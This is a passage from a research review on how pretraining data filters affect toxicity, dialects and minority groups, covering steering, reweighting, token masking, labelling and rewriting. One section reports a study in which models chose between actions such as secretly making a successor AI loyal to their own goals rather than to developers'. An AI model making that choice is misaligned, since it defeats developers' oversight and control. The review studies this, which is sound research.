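Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept has its own direction and 1 if it shares one completely. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as the training data included more examples of a rare pattern. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen very little of it will represent it in a direction shared with unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity will damage those concepts too.

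The team then used a technique called steering. They found the 30 parts of each model whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of openings, along with the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text and treatment | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
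|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after the same steering. Strong steering also did more damage to its predictions, so it is fairer to compare results with a similar loss. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. At a loss of about 2.85, it was much less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The team had also used Toxigen texts to study how the models represent toxicity, so RealToxicityPrompts may be the better guide.

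Steering is unusual in commercial models, but the advantage also appeared with more common methods. After training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the clean model scored 29.7, while their losses were almost the same. The gap was much smaller after ordinary training on example answers, when they scored 25.8 and 28.0 respectively. Under steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank with more.

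The paper calls this a definitive answer to whether toxic text should be filtered, which is too strong. The models were small, and the grading relied on Perspective. Adding the 4chan text also increased the total amount of training data, so a fair test would train another model with the same amount of harmless forum conversation added. 4chan is also unlike the harmless pages that filters delete by mistake. The experiment gives a reason to keep some real abuse in the training data, which is a different argument from keeping a minority's ordinary writing, though both are reasons to use milder filters.

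### What the unfiltered pool won at

Mohri and colleagues make the broadest case against filtering, since models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text eventually beat those trained on any of their five filtered versions. But they measured prediction loss and performance on some standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, not harm. They calculated loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts, all fairly clean. The results don't show how often the models would insult someone or how well they predict a minority dialect. The filters also targeted language, repetition and quality rather than abuse.

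The experiments also used far less data than the trillions of tokens developers use. The main comparison had a pool of 670 million tokens, and the largest pool had 10 billion. In such a small pool, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on them repeatedly. The researchers project that models trained on the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake those trained on a version filtered like RefinedWeb, the second strictest of the five filters, at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

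Their explanation is that a large enough model can separate useless text from useful text. When they added documents with the words in random order to the pool, the smallest model got worse. A 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, did better with moderate amounts of this scrambled text than without it. It could presumably still learn from the scrambled text that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

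A simple mathematical model behaves in the same way. Suppose a model has room for *r* patterns, and the data contain ρ patterns that never share the same inputs, with strengths σ₁ to σ_ρ in descending order. The lowest possible error is then:

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ + unavoidable noise

A small model has to leave out the weakest patterns, so useless patterns can displace useful ones. Once *r* reaches ρ, the sum is zero and the extra patterns do no harm.

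This doesn't hold for text that is wrong in a way the model can't detect. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn that claim. But when they searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions in four subjects, they found that documents supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as those contradicting it. For questions about a despised minority, hostile answers may well outnumber fair ones, and researchers have no answer key with which to make the same count.

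*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German models trained on limited data, comes to the opposite conclusion about filtering. It recommends filtering strictly and training on the remaining text several times instead of using as much different text as possible. Both results may be right, since the advantage Mohri and colleagues found for unfiltered text appears only with large models and long training. The German study doesn't settle the question of bias either, and recommends that future work test how quality filters affect different groups.

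### Text about AI changes how a model behaves

Loss and toxicity scores are weak evidence of whether a model adopts attitudes from its corpus. The best recent evidence on this concerns descriptions of AI systems rather than of people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) examines whether stories and articles about dangerous AI lead a model to behave like the systems they describe.

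In one study, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They replaced the affected documents, about 9% of the total, with repeats of others to keep the total the same. Two other models were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either well or badly.

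The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table gives the share of bad choices. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

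| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text changed the models' behaviour, but adding good examples changed it far more. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned almost nothing about such situations, whereas the good examples often described an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The effect persisted after all the models had been through the same training in following instructions and declining harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Oddly, the model trained with bad examples did better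 than the unfiltered one after this training, which resembles Li and colleagues' results with 4chan.

A choice between two written options is a crude test of behaviour, and the team trained each model only once. The good examples also reduced average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Still, the differences are large, and they appeared on questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover. If models learn from their corpus how an AI assistant behaves, they could plausibly learn in the same way how a Muslim neighbour or a trans colleague behaves. A filter that removed the ordinary accounts of such people and left the hostile ones would then distort what the model learns about their behaviour as well as reduce its vocabulary, though the experiment didn't test this.

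### From a biased filter to a biased model

Counts of deleted text have documented well that filters remove more text from some groups than from others. The evidence that the trained models then make worse predictions for those groups comes mainly from DeepMind's 2021 models and the FineWeb developers' measurements on tweets. Both found this effect, although the filters were quite different. Neither comparison separates the effect of losing a group's text from the effect of having a smaller or more formal corpus in general. Trhlik and colleagues included a control that did this for stereotypes.

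The claim that worse predictions lead to worse service is an inference. None of these studies tested whether a chatbot built on a model with filtered pretraining data gives useful answers to someone who writes in African American English about, say, a problem with their landlord. Xu and colleagues' experiment came closest, but its readers judged completions of half-finished tweets by a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters.

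Later training might repair some of the damage. Longpre and colleagues found that it reduces the effects of pretraining data without eliminating them, and Tice and colleagues found lasting effects on behaviour, but neither team studied dialects. The effect of filtering on larger models is also hard to predict. They can learn more from rare text, which should help small groups, but developers now apply much stricter quality filters than they did in 2021, and larger models can't learn from the text those filters remove.

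C4's word list is the best-known example of biased removal, yet its effect on how well models handle African American English has only been inferred. Longpre and colleagues trained one model with the list and one without it, but they compared them on toxicity. Measuring the loss of both models on the tweets that Welbl and colleagues used would show whether the list made the model worse at the dialect, and would take very little computing.

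## Can filtering be made less biased?

Developers can make filtering less biased by giving extra weight to the text that a filter keeps, deleting words instead of whole pages, labeling or rewriting harmful text, or publishing what a filter removes so that others can check it. Most of these methods have worked in experiments for their original purpose, but the experiments rarely measured the effects on particular groups. With every method, someone still has to decide what counts as harmful.

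### Giving the remaining text more weight

OpenAI tried this in 2022 with DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI chose strict thresholds because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

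The filters also removed more images of women than of men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Given the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered images produced more men than women, and one trained on the filtered images produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* names the same two causes for DALL·E 3.

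OpenAI kept the filters but gave the remaining images different weights. An image with a weight of 2 affects training as if it appeared twice. To estimate the weights, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections, and had it estimate which collection each image came from:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

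The same method would work for text. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages, of which 100 are in a dialect, and a filter as uneven as C4's word list keeps 58 of those and 9,286 of the other 9,900. The dialect's share falls from 1% to 0.62%. To restore it, each dialect page gets a weight of 1.61, the ratio of the old share to the new one, and every other page gets a weight just under 1. The 58 pages then count as 93.4 out of 9,344, or 1%.

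The second classifier must not be too accurate. If it could predict exactly which images the filter removes, it would classify every remaining image as one that passes and give them all the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could detect only broad categories. OpenAI did not have to list the groups that needed correcting. With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original levels, and the model's images were much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

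Weights can only restore the proportions of the unfiltered collection, in which most of the CEOs were presumably already men. They also can't restore a kind of text the filter has removed entirely, because no pages of that kind are left to weight. If a word list deletes every page where friends greet each other with a reclaimed slur, the extra weight goes to whatever else the classifier groups with those pages. That could include the advertisements imitating African American English that Deas and colleagues found in C4. If the filter keeps only one page in a hundred, that page's weight will be close to 100, and the model may memorise it.

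The formula also treats justified and mistaken removals alike. If a filter correctly deletes 90% of the pornography in a corpus, the remaining 10% gets a weight of about 10, which cancels out the filtering. To correct only the mistakes, a developer first has to judge which deleted pages were harmless.

### Deleting words instead of pages

Much of the harmless text that filters delete is in the same document as text they were meant to remove. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) collected 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that fail Dolma's toxicity filter. Of those tokens, 46% were in sentences that Dolma's own classifier rated almost certainly harmless, and only 16% were in sentences it rated almost certainly toxic.

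Neil Rathi and Alec Radford go further in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and filter individual tokens. As a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They chose 600 internal features of a language model that respond to medical subjects and used them to help label tokens. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token to distinguish, for example, a virus in a patient from one in a computer.

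They then compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. With masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With hiding, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a blank marker replaces each one so the model never sees it.

The largest model with hidden tokens, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When the researchers deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. They also tried many thresholds on models with 521 million parameters and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The largest models showed no noticeable loss in subjects further from medicine.

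Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with hidden tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Hiding only the listed words, instead of deleting every page that contains one, could keep far more text. A biography of someone called Dick, for example, would lose only the first name. Filtering with C4's word list deleted 42 billion tokens on about 30 million pages. If each page contained three tokens of listed words, hiding only those would have removed 90 million tokens, or about 0.2% as many.

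But nobody has tested whether this helps groups whose writing is filtered out too often. If a filter hides a reclaimed slur everywhere, the model may learn more of the surrounding dialect but not the word's friendly use. If it hides the word "lesbian", a page about a lesbian couple's wedding becomes a page about an unspecified couple. A developer who counted only pages would miss this loss, because the filter would have kept every page. Politely worded contempt is also hard to remove this way, because no single word expresses it. Rathi and Radford point out that toxicity differs from medicine because the same tokens occur in toxic and harmless text.

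Even when the cuts are smaller, a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge has good reason to set a threshold that also deletes plenty of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and even slightly more errors made the filter much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering the threshold, which removes more harmless text. *DETER* gives another reason for strict filtering. At the threshold that best balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in its corpus, and even a few such documents can restore much of a model's ability to predict medical text.

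### Labelling harmful text

A developer can also leave harmful text in the corpus and mark it as harmful. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, depending on its score from a toxicity classifier. The model learned what kind of text follows each marker. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

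The model trained with markers produced text with an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without them. Models trained on filtered text were also much less toxic than the model without markers, but they were worse than it at predicting the last word of a passage, while the model with markers was slightly better. Using the markers throughout pretraining worked better than introducing them near the end. These models had only 124 million parameters, but according to Arnett and colleagues, Google used similar markers on part of the training data for its much larger PaLM 2.

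The label can also be an ordinary sentence. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used scores from Perspective to add phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post" to some of the training text. They tested four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the RealToxicityPrompts openings. When they put a similar phrase before each opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 61% lower than for models trained on unlabelled text. Replacing the most toxic 4% of the text with harmless text lowered that chance by only 17%, though a stricter filter might have come closer to the labelled models' result. The labelled models also became slightly better at recognising offensive text, by 1.3% on average, whereas several filtered models described earlier became worse.

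Most of the reduction in toxicity disappeared without the phrase. A model trained on labelled text has still learned to write abuse, and anyone who can run it themselves can leave out the marker or use the "bad" one.

Marking sentences with a biased classifier causes its own problems. Suppose 1% of a corpus's harmless sentences are in a dialect, and the classifier marks 26% of these as bad but only 4.5% of the other harmless sentences. Sap and colleagues found these error rates for one of their classifiers.

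| Harmless sentences | Share in the dialect |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Marked "good" | 0.78% |
| Marked "bad" | 5.5% |

If the model always writes after the "good" marker, it will use the dialect about as rarely as if a filter had deleted the sentences marked "bad". It should understand the dialect better than a model trained on the filtered data, because it trained on every sentence. But it has also learned from thousands of examples that the dialect tends to follow the "bad" marker, which it would not have learned if those sentences had been deleted. None of the studies of labelling described here measured this effect on a dialect.

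Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tried to avoid teaching the model to write harmful text. Like Rathi and Radford's masking, their method lets the model read toxic sentences without training it to predict them. The model still has to make sense of them to predict the harmless sentences that follow. They tested this by further training a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from the Reddit documents. It became better at recognising toxicity than a model trained on the same text in the usual way, without the increase in toxic output. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition.

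They also tried penalising the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability. The penalised model was worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit posts, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1. The researchers suggest that the penalty made the model treat anything resembling Reddit as less likely. If a classifier mistook a dialect for abuse, the penalty could do the same to the dialect in general, so masking is probably safer when the labels are unreliable.

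### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with rewriting. They scored web pages for harm, then had a language model rewrite the milder cases with an explanation of what was wrong. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into moral lessons based on those conversations. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the data, then trained them further on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this further training. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row before it.

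| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus a tag on harmful text | about 8% |

Strict filtering did worse than no filtering, perhaps because the model had never seen harmful text and had not learned how to respond to it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the same methods with different starting points. Some models had rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the beginning. Others got them after training on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and one saw only safe pages throughout. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe before any later training, and the two with a delayed start were the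 safest.

Starting immediately worked best when the researchers also used the tag while the model generated text. This method considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. If the tags are biased against a dialect, the method would steer the model away from that dialect at every step. The models were also trained on different amounts of rewritten text, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. However, the safest models were not always those trained on the most rewritten text.

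These results are about harmful requests rather than the treatment of groups, and rewriting can remove information that a group would want to keep. One example in *Safety Pretraining* is a web page about a postcard of a lynching. The original gives the place and year, Duluth in 1920, identifies the victims as Black, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The part of their conversation printed in the paper calls lynching a painful part of history connected with racism, but omits the place, the year, the race of the victims and the trade in souvenirs. It also says the people were hanging from trees, which the original does not mention.

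A model trained on this version would learn less about what happened, though a person might call it a gentler account of the same facts. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) objects more generally that a model used to write training text has biases from its own training, so rewriting changes the source of the bias without removing the problem. Trhlik and colleagues suspected this when their polite rewrites did so little to reduce stereotyping. Rewriting also gives the language model more control than a filter has, because the model determines both which pages are unacceptable and what text replaces them.

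### Stating what counts as harmful

The definition of harm in a classifier is spread over thousands of labels, which makes it difficult to discuss. Ngo and colleagues made theirs easier to read by using the short statements described earlier, which they tested as continuations of each document. A document's score is its highest result for any of the statements:

score(*d*) = max log P(*t* | *d*), over all statements *t*

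They first applied a word list and then removed documents that scored above −4, which made the corpus 3.7% smaller. A model with 355 million parameters trained on the result wrote less toxic text than one trained after the word list alone, and did better on two text-prediction tests.

One advantage of this method is that anyone can read the statements and object to them. However, it does not work equally well for every group. Statements about politics found harmful text more effectively than statements about sexism or homophobia. The researchers suspect that news was over-represented in their corpus, and they warn that the method may miss kinds of harmful text that are rarer in it. The program also read only the opening of each document, at most 384 tokens including the statement, so it could miss harmful text that came later. Smaller models, which would have needed less computing, did not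 reliably find the right documents.

Ngo and colleagues also warn that a government or company could use their method to remove its opponents' arguments from a corpus. Nothing in the formula would prevent this. A short, readable definition is easier to criticise, but only if the developer publishes it.

Likelihoods can introduce a bias of their own when developers use them to find unusual text. *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses them to find private information, because a phone number or password is hard to predict. It masks the selected tokens and keeps the rest, which preserves far more text than deleting whole records. In one experiment, deleting every record with a selected token left only 293. But names and expressions from a small community may also be hard to predict if the model's training data rarely included them, so the filter could select them too often. Developers would need to check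 for this before using such a filter on text from many communities.

### Showing what was removed

Some developers already publish fairly detailed records. *FLUX* (2026), a report on preparing web data, gives the number of documents and tokens that each filter removed from a sample of 425 billion tokens. The language check removed 81% of the tokens. A rule against short pages removed 9 million documents but only about 0.1% of the tokens. A blocklist of websites removed 12,057 documents. Publishing these counts lets outsiders find errors. For example, the report's table gives the blocklist's share of the tokens as 0.26%, but the share calculated from its counts is about 0.004%.

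These records show how much each filter removed, but not whose pages it removed. Maini and colleagues propose a "report card" for every dataset, with the distribution of its safety scores and the frequency of phrases from 14 categories of harm. A developer could use it to see how much abuse remains, but not how much harmless writing the filter had deleted.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing word lists together with figures on how often they flag text about different groups. These figures would be more useful if they gave the share of harmless pages about each group that the filter keeps. A developer could estimate this share from a hand-checked sample for each group. If a sample had 400 harmless pages and the filter kept 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If the filter works on tokens, the developer should also count how many mentions of the group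 remain on those pages.

Publishing the deleted text would allow better checks, but it would also circulate abuse and private information again. For text from Common Crawl, a developer could instead publish the address and date of each deleted page and the filter that removed it. Researchers could then look up the pages in the public archive without the developer distributing another copy.

People would still disagree about which removals were mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of the affected groups, but the choices of their own two readers show how difficult the decisions can be. The readers wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as goods and to keep 22 so that sex workers would remain visible, and both sets included advertisements. They also wanted to remove 32 sentences for treating people as objects on the basis of race and to keep 37 for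 representing a group. Sex workers might well disagree among themselves about the advertisements, and so might Black readers about a reclaimed slur. Consulting them would tell developers about uses of a word that they might otherwise mistake for abuse, but it would not produce a single correct definition of harm.

The people consulted could also help to decide which deleted pages to restore. OpenAI filtered strictly because it reasoned that it could always teach a model more later. When a filter has removed much of a group's writing, this works only if the developer can still find the deleted pages and someone tells it which ones matter.
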